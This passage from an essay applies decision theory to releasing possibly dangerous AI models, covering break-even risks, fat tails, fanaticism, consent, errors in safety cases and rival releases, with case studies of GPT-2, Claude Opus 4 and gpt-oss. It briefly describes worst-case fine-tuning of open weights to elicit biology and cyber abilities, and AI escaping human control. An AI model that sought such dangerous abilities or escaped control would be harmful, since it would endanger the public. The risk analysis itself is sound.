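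*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that maximising expected utility and maximising long-run growth lead to the same choices when the utility function matches the way wealth grows. It also warns that people whose utility functions don't match will end up poorer. A commenter on *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* objects that most such arguments count only against risk-neutral utility. Economists can also account for repetition directly. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) points out that a bet worth taking once may not be worth taking 50 times in a row.

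The same reply applies to a release that could end civilisation. Let world income be Y, the discount rate r, the yearly benefit of releasing models b and the yearly chance of ruin p. Without the releases, the future is worth Y/r. With them it is worth (Y + b)/(r + p), because a chance of not surviving reduces the value of later years just as discounting does. The two are equal when p = rb/Y, which is 1 in 570,000 for the figures above, the same break-even chance as for a single release. An analyst who counts the full loss when deciding on the first release therefore reaches the right answer for the series without a separate rule about ruin. The argument of Taleb and colleagues does hold against an analyst who enters $1 trillion as the loss from a disaster that would end civilisation.

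### Where exponential utility breaks down

Exponential utility might seem the natural choice for someone who fears enormous losses, but it gives absurd answers when the loss is many times larger than the risk tolerance, R. Suppose the API's catastrophe would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion. In billions, L is 10,000, and with R = 250 the break-even probability is

p* = (e^(10/250) − 1) / (e^(10,000/250) − 1) ≈ 0.041 / (2.4 × 10^17)

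which is about 2 in 10^19. Under risk neutrality it is 0.1%. Nobody can estimate a probability anywhere near 2 in 10^19, so in practice this developer can never release anything that might cause such a loss.

When the loss is this large, the certainty equivalent is roughly B − L + R ln(1/p). Making the catastrophe ten times less likely improves it by only R ln 10, or $576 billion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $10 trillion is therefore treated as equivalent to a certain loss of about $3.1 trillion, although its expected loss is $10.

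Using the R of 57,000 calculated earlier for world society gives a break-even probability of 0.09%, which avoids the problem at this scale. The problem recurs when losses are many times larger than that R.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Infinities can also appear in the calculation even when nobody assumes an infinite loss. In Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, they come from uncertainty about how likely extreme outcomes are. The argument has four steps.

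1. Future consumption depends on a growth rate that follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is.
2. People estimate the width from a limited number of observations. They can never exclude a very wide curve, so averaging over all possible widths gives a distribution with a *fat tail*, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly.
3. As consumption falls towards zero, an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit. Its value rises faster than the probability falls.
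4. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and people should give up almost anything today to secure a little consumption later.

Weitzman calls this the *dismal theorem*. It requires a potential loss with no known upper limit, a utility function that stays risk-averse as consumption approaches zero, and too little knowledge to rule out the fat tail.

An analyst can get rid of the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies. Weitzman does this and ties the minimum to λ, the value of civilisation per person as a multiple of present consumption. But the answer then depends on λ. With relative risk aversion of 2, Weitzman's utility function implies that people would give up a share λq/(1 + λq) of their consumption to remove a chance q of the end of civilisation.

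| λ | Share given up to remove a 0.5% chance | Share given up to remove a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 91% |

A λ of 100 is close to ordinary estimates of what people will pay to protect their own lives. Weitzman presumes the figure for a whole civilisation is much higher, but nobody knows how much higher. The API's benefit would justify a chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 1.1 million if λ is 100, and about 1 in 114 million if λ is 10,000.

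A fat tail can change a release decision even without risk aversion. Suppose the API has a 0.1% chance of causing at least 100,000 deaths, and consider two cases, one where epidemics with ten times as many deaths are 100 times as rare and one where they are ten times as rare. The table shows the API's expected loss in each case, in billions of dollars, depending on the largest death toll the analyst includes.

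| Largest possible death toll | 100 times as rare | Ten times as rare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 million | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| 8 billion | 2.0 | 12.3 |

In the middle column, the worst cases hardly matter. In the last column, the API is better than trusted access if no epidemic could kill more than about 270 million people, and worse if one could. The developer can't determine from records of past epidemics which column is right for an engineered one.

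In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepts the mathematics of the dismal theorem but thinks its conditions rarely hold. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10^20. No society behaves like that, so Nordhaus would treat zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

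The tail also has to be fat enough. In a simplified version, the infinity appears only if relative risk aversion is at least k + 1, where k is a number that is smaller for fatter tails. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With k = 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show. Using the estimate for the worst falls lowers the requirement to about 3.4. These were also national disasters, during which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so they may be a poor guide to a global epidemic.

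Nordhaus's most useful point for a release decision is that the theorem leaves out policy. If the worst outcomes are equally likely whatever people do, they give no reason to choose one option over another, however terrible they are. A developer therefore needs to know how much releasing its model would change the chance of the worst epidemics, which is the marginal risk in the tail.

Weitzman had already answered part of this by pointing out that removing the infinity leaves a very large number that depends on an arbitrary minimum or cut-off. An analyst who ignores the tail should therefore have to explain why. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" and biotechnology among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but worries less about genetically modified crops because countless genetic combinations have already occurred in nature. Taleb and colleagues, however, chose those crops as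 their main example of a risk of ruin, so a general argument about catastrophic tails evidently doesn't settle which technologies have them.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Philosophers also disagree about whether a tiny chance of a large enough disaster should ever outweigh a certain benefit. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes *fanaticism* as the view that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no limit on how bad an outcome can be is a fanatic in this sense.

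Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every alternative has a drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a 99.9% chance, then for one that gives 100 years with a 99.8% chance, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

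There are only three possible responses. Under a *reckless* theory, we accept every exchange in the series and so give up a sure thing for almost no chance of something vast. Under a *timid* theory, we reject at least one exchange and so refuse an improvement, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas note that the same problem arises for losses. Someone reckless about losses would accept any certain harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one.

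The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts this conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly because the alternatives seem worse. Those who reject fanaticism may need to find out what happened in an ancient civilisation, which they cannot affect, before they can rank two present-day options.

Bradley Monton, by contrast, would ignore sufficiently small probabilities, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. The simple version fails because an analyst can divide any outcome into less likely ones. If the threshold is one in a million, the rule ignores the API's 0.1% chance of catastrophe once someone lists it as 2,000 different attacks with a chance of one in 2 million each. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. But a developer that ignored the worst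 0.01% of cases for each release could make a hundred releases with a 0.009% risk each and never count their combined risk of about 0.9%.

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit utility, so that beyond some point further losses hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a limit, because an additional year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less after many others. A limit on good outcomes also makes present choices depend on remote events. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would count for almost nothing. A limit on bad outcomes can make people gamble when things are already terrible. If losing 4 billion lives is almost as bad as possible, a 60% chance of losing 8 billion looks better than losing 4 billion for certain, even though it means 800 million more expected deaths.

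This dispute has limited relevance to misuse, because probabilities between 0.01% and 1% are not tiny by these philosophers' standards. If only people alive today count, the loss also cannot exceed 8 billion lives, or $80,000 trillion at $10 million per life. The API's benefit would then justify a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone, which is very small but not absurd.

Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Counting their lives at the same value lowers the break-even chance to 1 in 10 trillion. Häggström has come to think that bringing future generations into arguments about AI is impractical and unnecessary, since the people alive now are reason enough to worry. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. Häggström takes that figure seriously but would not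 forbid a release because of it alone, given how unsettled the theory is.

### Four repairs, applied to the example

Suppose one in 10,000 of the catastrophes in the worked example would kill everyone. The yearly chance of that happening is then 1 in 100 million for trusted access, 1 in 10 million for the API and 1 in a million for open weights. The expected value is $1.1 billion for trusted access, $1 billion for the API and −$76 billion for open weights. Adding this assumption, which is a guess, lowers the API's expected value from $9 billion to $1 billion.

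*Bounded utility* removes that guess from the decision. If no loss can count for more than $100 trillion, the API is worth $8.99 billion and is clearly the best option. But under this limit, the death of everyone counts as no worse than the death of 10 million people, which few people believe.

A developer can set an *absolute limit* on the chance of ruin, then use expected value to choose among the options that meet it. A limit of 1 in 5 million a year allows the API, while a limit of 1 in 20 million makes trusted access the best choice. This keeps extinction from dominating every calculation without treating it as a moderate loss. But nobody can tell by testing a model whether the chance is 1 in 5 million or 1 in 20 million.

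*Minimax regret* is a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. For each way the world might turn out, the analyst calculates each option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option would have done. The analyst then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows the regrets in billions of dollars for the original trillion-dollar catastrophe.

| What turns out to be true | Withhold | Trusted access | Public API | Open weights |
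|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack would succeed | 14 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| An attack would succeed only with open weights | 10 | 8 | 0 | 996 |
| An attack would succeed with the API or open weights | 2 | 0 | 992 | 988 |
| An attack would succeed with any release | 0 | 998 | 990 | 986 |

Withholding is easily the best choice, because its largest regret is 14. If someone adds one more possibility, an epidemic costing $1 trillion that any form of release would prevent, the largest regret from withholding rises to 1,014, and the API becomes the best choice with a largest regret of 992. Because the rule ignores probabilities, the epidemic would reverse the decision even if its chance were one in a billion, so whoever lists the possibilities has a great deal of influence over the result.

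A *precautionary bar on ruin*, as Taleb and colleagues propose, rules out every release in the modified example, since none is nearly certain to be safe. In the original example, the worst case is 100,000 deaths, which doesn't count as ruin, so the bar doesn't apply and the API has the highest expected value. A regulator using this rule has to decide whether an attack could spread without limit, but doesn't have to estimate a probability. Experts might find that easier to judge for a contagious disease than for an attack on a computer network, where the damage depends on what else is connected.

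None of the four is satisfactory alone. An absolute limit seems the least bad for a regulator because people can see the number and argue about it. However, the regulator may have to apply the limit through a cruder test, such as whether the model helps with attacks that spread.

### Withholding can be irreversible too

Withholding the model can also cause irreversible harm, though comparisons of this kind often treat it as the option that keeps every choice open. The developer can still release the model later, but by then people may have died of diseases it would have helped to cure. At $10 million per life, the API's yearly benefit is equivalent to saving 1,000 people. If just a tenth of that benefit came from saving lives, withholding the model for a year would result in 100 deaths, the same as the expected number from releasing it.

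Defences raise the same problem. In the earlier example, the API raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.6% by helping attackers. If defenders could use the API to cut that combined risk by more than a sixth, releasing it would make a catastrophe less likely overall. A developer that withholds the model for a year can still release it later, but defenders will have lost a year of using it, and a rival may have helped the attackers by then.

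Weitzman finds irreversibility on both sides of climate policy as well. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, and nobody can recover the money spent on clean technology that turns out to be unnecessary. Aaronson bases his 2% partly on a similar thought, that humanity faces other threats and AI might remove some of them.

A precautionary bar is considerably weaker if the model could help to prevent a ruinous epidemic, because the bar then seems to forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. The two options still aren't equal. Delay usually does its damage gradually, and a developer that sees the harm growing can end the delay, but nobody can recall weights that have been published. This is a reason to prefer a reversible release over withholding, if one can deliver most of the benefit, and to be most reluctant to publish the weights.

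### Consent

The calculations so far add up gains and losses but leave out whether the people who bear the risk agreed to it. Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a gap in an opening bridge, which would save the family in the car five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in it. The driver at least asks the family, but Häggström points out that Sam Altman, in deciding whether to release a new OpenAI model, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives might be at stake.

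The argument is about AI that escapes human control and could cause extinction, but misuse also raises the question of consent. The victims of an engineered epidemic would include people who had never used the model or earned anything from it.

Medicine requires informed consent from the people put at risk, but Häggström doubts that this rule suits large engineering projects. Giving every affected person a veto would stop nearly all such projects, but without a veto some people bear a risk they haven't agreed to. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Until then, developers should have to show before a release that the risk is small.

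Consent cannot be necessary for every risk, however small. Häggström accepts that crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, yet people cross streets without a public vote. The API's one-in-80-million yearly risk to each person is far below many risks that drivers and factories impose on strangers. The API still seems to call for consent because one company's decision exposes everyone at once, for a benefit that goes largely to its customers and owners.

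Voters also cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries. American voters could authorise an American company's release, but people in India or Nigeria would be just as exposed to an epidemic without having had a vote. Voters who come to regret approving a hosted model can elect a government that shuts it down, but no later electorate can reverse the release of open weights.

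## Errors in the estimates and the choices of other developers

A range of estimates reflects uncertainty about the inputs to a calculation, but it does not account for mistakes in the reasoning that connects them or dangers that nobody thought to include. The result also depends on what other developers do, which the calculations so far have mostly treated as fixed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

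Suppose a developer's safety argument concludes that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is, the total is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00051, or about 1 in 2,000. That is about 50 times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so refining the original estimate would hardly help.

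The table applies the same doubt to the worked example, in billions of dollars.

| Form of release | Estimated chance | Chance allowing for error | Expected value | Certainty equivalent at R = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.4 | −5.9 |
| Public API | 0.1% | 0.149% | 8.5 | −9.2 |
| Open weights | 1% | 1.04% | 3.6 | −96.8 |

The risk of trusted access rises sixfold, while the risk of open weights hardly changes. The API still has the highest expected value, but a developer with R = 250 would now withhold the model instead of choosing trusted access. A 5% risk is probably too high for trusted access, since few people could exploit the mistake and the developer could switch the model off. At 0.5%, trusted access would be almost exactly as good as withholding.

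Nobody can measure these percentages directly. Ord and colleagues start from retractions of medical papers, citing an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. The risk if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough figures anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger also had no large trials to rely on.

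Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately for errors. A misuse estimate might rest on a wrong theory of what stops attackers, leave out people who would attempt an attack only if it became easier, or use a median where a mean is needed. Experts make such mistakes even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

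A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the chance of one way of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the report had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, but the people running the collider could not have known that it would be.

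An error in estimating an ordinary risk may be as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, but an error in an estimate close to zero is more likely to make it too low, because almost any other answer is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they reply that not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. This reply does not help a developer whose model has a known way of causing harm.

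A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the total risk falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 67,000. But if the second is wrong in a fifth of the cases where the first is, the total risk is about 1 in 9,000. A developer might argue both that novices can't use its model and that its safeguards would stop them. If the same red team supplied the evidence for both, one mistake could undermine both arguments, so the second may reduce the risk much less than an independent argument would.

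### Stating the doubt

A safety case often ends with an unqualified claim, such as that releasing a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how a developer could determine how much confidence such a claim deserves. They compare this to judging a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from the forecast itself.

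Researchers tried a method called Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case for cyber misuse. The part they examined claimed that a company would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. That claim holds only if all seven of its components hold. If the components are independent, each needs 99.3% confidence for the claim to reach 95%, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% in the components, confidence in the claim was only 17%.

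Even 95% confidence in the argument would not be enough when the possible harm is a catastrophe. A 5% chance that the argument is wrong, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, adds 0.25 percentage points to the risk, which is more than twice the API's estimated risk.

Multiplying confidences also gives a developer that adds a necessary but slightly uncertain step a lower score than one that leaves the step out, so a careful safety case can look worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 says the final number means little by itself and is better for comparing versions of an argument or finding its weakest part. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such numbers negatively and only one positively.

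The more useful proposals from Barrett and colleagues concern who looks for doubts and how executives hear about them. The team that writes a safety case wants it to succeed, so the company should appoint challengers, first from its own staff and then from outside, to find flaws in it. An executive would then see a simple chart rating the evidence, the reasoning, the agreement among reviewers with different incentives, and the numerical confidence. The evaluator would also sign a statement listing the doubts they had explored and the evidence that would prove their conclusion wrong. Barrett and colleagues would describe a risk as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of safety, because the positive wording can make people more willing to take it.

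They also asked 50 simulated experts, all running on one small OpenAI model, to judge particular doubts. The panel gave a 67% chance that developers have reasons to keep a model running when they should shut it down. Its answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but the panel has the same weakness as Landolt and colleagues' simulated panel.

### Finding the missing scenarios

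An argument can be sound for the kinds of attack it considers and still omit an important one. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list of scenarios. A group of writers invents a detailed catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate its yearly probability and the loss it would cause. An agency adds the result to its total, publishes both, and asks for another scenario. Similarly, the US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks.

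A type of catastrophe that would happen λ times a year on average, with an average loss of ξ, adds λξ to the expected yearly loss. Without the exercise, an analyst who notices only a share π of these scenarios underestimates that loss by (1 − π)λξ. Suppose the writers find ten ways for an API to cause a trillion-dollar catastrophe, each with a yearly chance of 0.005%. Together they add $0.5 billion to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who thought of only four of them would miss $0.3 billion of that.

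Keeping the writers and underwriters apart also protects against exaggeration. People easily mistake a frightening story for a likely one, and someone who didn't write the story can more easily give it a probability close to zero.

The method is a proposal, and its main weakness is that nobody can check the underwriters' estimates against events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently guess too high, adding scenarios will make the total less accurate. The scenarios also must not overlap, or the agency will count some risks twice. Writers may favour dramatic or familiar events, attackers could learn from what the agency publishes, and the exercise will miss some catastrophes however long it continues. For a release decision, the underwriters would also have to estimate each scenario's losses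 with and without the model, because a list of disasters does not measure the model's marginal risk.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a developer whose estimates are right on average should expect the option it chooses to turn out worse than estimated. An option can look best because it is good or because the developer overestimated it, so choosing the option with the highest estimate favours overestimated ones. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

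In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option expects an average gain of 0.85 and gets nothing. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

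The problem shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and reported that the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

The curse affects risk estimates too. Suppose a developer tests three sets of safeguards, each of which actually leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the three estimates will typically be about 0.055%. With 30 sets, it will be about 0.025%. A developer that keeps adjusting its safeguards until an estimate falls below a limit may therefore have got a low estimate by chance, without making the model safer.

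The optimizer's curse also affects decision trees, because rollback keeps the best-looking branch at every choice. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) explains that the choices may still be the best available, but the calculated value of the whole tree will be too high. A plan with many later choices can therefore look better than it should compared with a plan that has none. In 2007, Gelman and two co-authors suggested simulating the estimation process to measure the bias and adjust for it. They also suggested a Bayesian correction, which Smith and Winkler recommend too.

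The Bayesian correction moves each estimate towards a *prior*, which is what the analyst would have expected before doing the analysis. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, then

corrected value = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

V is the estimate, m is the prior average, τ is how much the true values of such options typically vary, and σ is the typical error in the estimate. A less reliable estimate moves further toward m.

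For example, suppose an analysis values open weights at $12 billion with a typical error of $10 billion, and a public API at $9 billion with a typical error of $3 billion. If the prior average is $3 billion and true values typically vary by $4 billion, the weight on the estimate, w, is 0.14 for open weights and 0.64 for the API. The corrected values are $4.2 billion and $6.8 billion, so the API becomes the better option.

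But the choice of prior can change which option looks best. If true values typically vary by $20 billion instead, the corrected values are $10.2 billion and $8.9 billion, and open weights again have the higher value. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the prior should come from, and *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which is about online experiments, warns that selection may make the choice of prior matter even more. The record of past AI releases, the obvious source, is a poor one. If none of them caused a catastrophe, moving a new estimate towards their average could hide the danger the analysis was meant to find. A developer should apply the correction to benefits and risks separately, and base the prior for risk on something other than its own record of safe releases.

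### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Suppose five developers have equivalent models whose release would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the power of 5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one releases is 67%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 89%.

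Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They assume that everyone involved wants what is best for the world and makes only honest mistakes. But companies earn money from releasing their models, so they may well be more likely to go ahead wrongly. On the other hand, developers that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a release would stay at 20% however many developers there were.

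Their principle is that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the effect of having several people who could act. They discuss three ways to do this. One is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, so that an optimist might learn what worried the others. That works only if competitors are willing and legally able to share what they know.

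If the developers can't talk to each other, each could correct its own judgement by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour of release. When four equally competent developers have held back, that is evidence that the fifth has made a mistake. To bring the chance that at least one of the five wrongly releases a model back down to 20%, each would have to cut its own chance from 20% to about 4.4%. A developer can also misread why the others haven't released, because they may have held back for commercial reasons or may not have finished their models.

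They could also defer to a vote or to an institution such as a regulator. Under majority rule, at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake, which has only a 5.8% chance of happening. The decision would be hard to enforce, however, because an outvoted developer would still have its model and could release it.

The main objection to deferring to the majority is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored it, and a habit of conformity might have stopped them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg take this seriously. The objection seems to me weaker for open weights than for most things, because a mistaken theory can be corrected after it is published, but released weights can't be recalled.

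The curse can also prevent beneficial releases. If five regulators can each block such a release, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The principle therefore applies to vetoes as well as releases. Giving more bodies a veto makes a harmful release less likely, but also makes it more likely that a useful model is never released.

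### When someone else will release it anyway

A developer may argue that its release adds little risk because a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. This is true only if the rival's model will be as good at the dangerous task, available to attackers with as few restrictions, and released whatever the developer decides. For example, publishing a model's weights can still add risk when the rival's equivalent model is hosted with strong safeguards.

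If a rival will publish equivalent weights in three months, the developer's choice affects only those three months, because attackers will have the rival's weights afterward. For that case, the table shows the value of each option in the worked example over the year, in billions of dollars, assuming benefits and risks arrive evenly.

| Rival publishes equal weights | Trusted access | Public API | Open weights |
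|---|---|---|---|
| Not this year | 1.9 | 9 | 4 |
| After 6.5 months | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| After 3 months | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1 |

The public API is the best choice in every row, because the rival's release reduces both the benefit and the harm that the developer's release adds. With a rival three months away, a developer that adjusted only the harm would value open weights at 14 − 2.5 = $11.5 billion and the API at 10 − 0.25 = $9.75 billion, and would mistakenly publish the weights.

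A fixed limit on marginal risk is more vulnerable to the argument that a rival will soon release a similar model, because the limit ignores benefits. Releasing open weights adds a 1% chance of catastrophe over a full year, but only 0.25% if a rival is three months away. If the rival is about five weeks away, the added risk is about 0.1%, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The relevant delay is the one for the dangerous ability, which may differ from the delay for general ability. Suppose open models are three months behind the best closed ones overall but six and a half months behind at hacking. A developer that cited the three-month delay to justify publishing the weights of a strong hacking model would be using the wrong figure. The longer delay would also leave time for the full 24-week head start for defenders that Landolt and colleagues calculated, whereas three months would allow only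 about half of it.

The argument is weakest when every developer uses it. If each of five companies releases its model only because it expects the others to release theirs, each can truthfully say that its own release made almost no difference, even though together they caused all of the added risk.

Successive releases can also raise the baseline one step at a time. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, and a regulator allows each new model to add up to 0.1 percentage points to whatever the risk is at the time. If the first release adds the full amount, the risk rises to 0.6%, and the next developer's model is measured against that. After ten such releases the yearly chance is 1.5%, three times the original figure, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. If the regulator had measured every model against the original 0.5%, it would have blocked the second release, which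 raised the risk to 0.7%.

Several company frameworks take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition slows a decline in safeguards across the industry but doesn't prevent it, because companies could each stay slightly safer than the least safe developer and still become less safe every year.

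The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's current policy addresses this problem by separating what the company promises to do alone from the stronger standard it recommends to all leading developers.

Such clauses are reasonable in principle, since a company that holds back a model while an equally dangerous one is freely available may give up a great deal and protect nobody. But they need to measure risk against two baselines. Comparison with the present level of risk shows how much a single release adds, and comparison with a fixed earlier level shows how much all the releases together have added.

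### Checks before relying on an analysis

1. Put the break-even probability beside the estimate, after allowing for errors in the argument. For the API, the estimate of 0.1% becomes 0.149%. That is well below the risk-neutral break-even figure of 1%, but about twice the figure of 0.076% at R = 250.
2. Give a range for every uncertain number, and say where in that range the best choice changes. Include the dangers that a scenario exercise has added, and be suspicious of an option that wins only on its least reliable estimate.
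3. State the baseline and its date. List any rival releases that the analysis assumes, and show the result if they come six months later or not at all.
4. Get estimates from people who have not seen the developer's figure or one another's, and publish them separately before averaging them. If their ranges do not overlap, the average will conceal the disagreement that matters most.

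## How developers have made release decisions, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other developers have published their reasons for releasing models that they thought might be dangerous. Readers can compare these accounts with the procedure to see which options each developer considered, whether it quantified the risk, what limit it applied and what it learned afterwards.

### GPT-2, released by size

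In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version with about 124 million. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to produce misleading news, spam or abuse on a large scale. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

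OpenAI could not recall any version it had published, but the smaller versions could do less harm. Between stages, it let outside researchers study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI gave no probability of misuse and set no limit on it. When it published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Holding the model back longer would have achieved little, because two graduate students had published a replication in August.

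The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight, but that worrying about it was reasonable at the time because OpenAI did not know what it had made.

### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold Anthropic couldn't rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public with stronger protections than any earlier Anthropic model, called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. It therefore added classifiers for content related to these weapons and tightened the security of the model's weights.

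A developer in this position has to weigh the risk of adding unnecessary safeguards against the risk of leaving out necessary ones. The earlier model with a 10% chance of being the dangerous kind has an expected harm of $1 billion a year on a public API. Safeguards that prevent 90% of that harm are worth adding if they cost less than $0.9 billion a year, including the value of lost customers and refused requests. Anthropic published no such calculation, but one like it would justify adding safeguards before the tests are conclusive.

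Tests were still inconclusive in April 2026, when Anthropic assessed the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview and found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes a similar threshold. Anthropic applied protections at least as strong as before and judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

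OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to imitate what a capable attacker might do by training the larger model further to make it as good as they could at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports the results.

The altered model performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields. Compared with open models already available for download, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

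Of these decisions, this one came closest to measuring marginal risk. OpenAI tested the model with its safeguards removed, which is the state that matters for open weights, and compared it with what attackers already had. But the comparison covered only ability, not how many people would try to misuse the model or how often they would succeed. The test was also limited to the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

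### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

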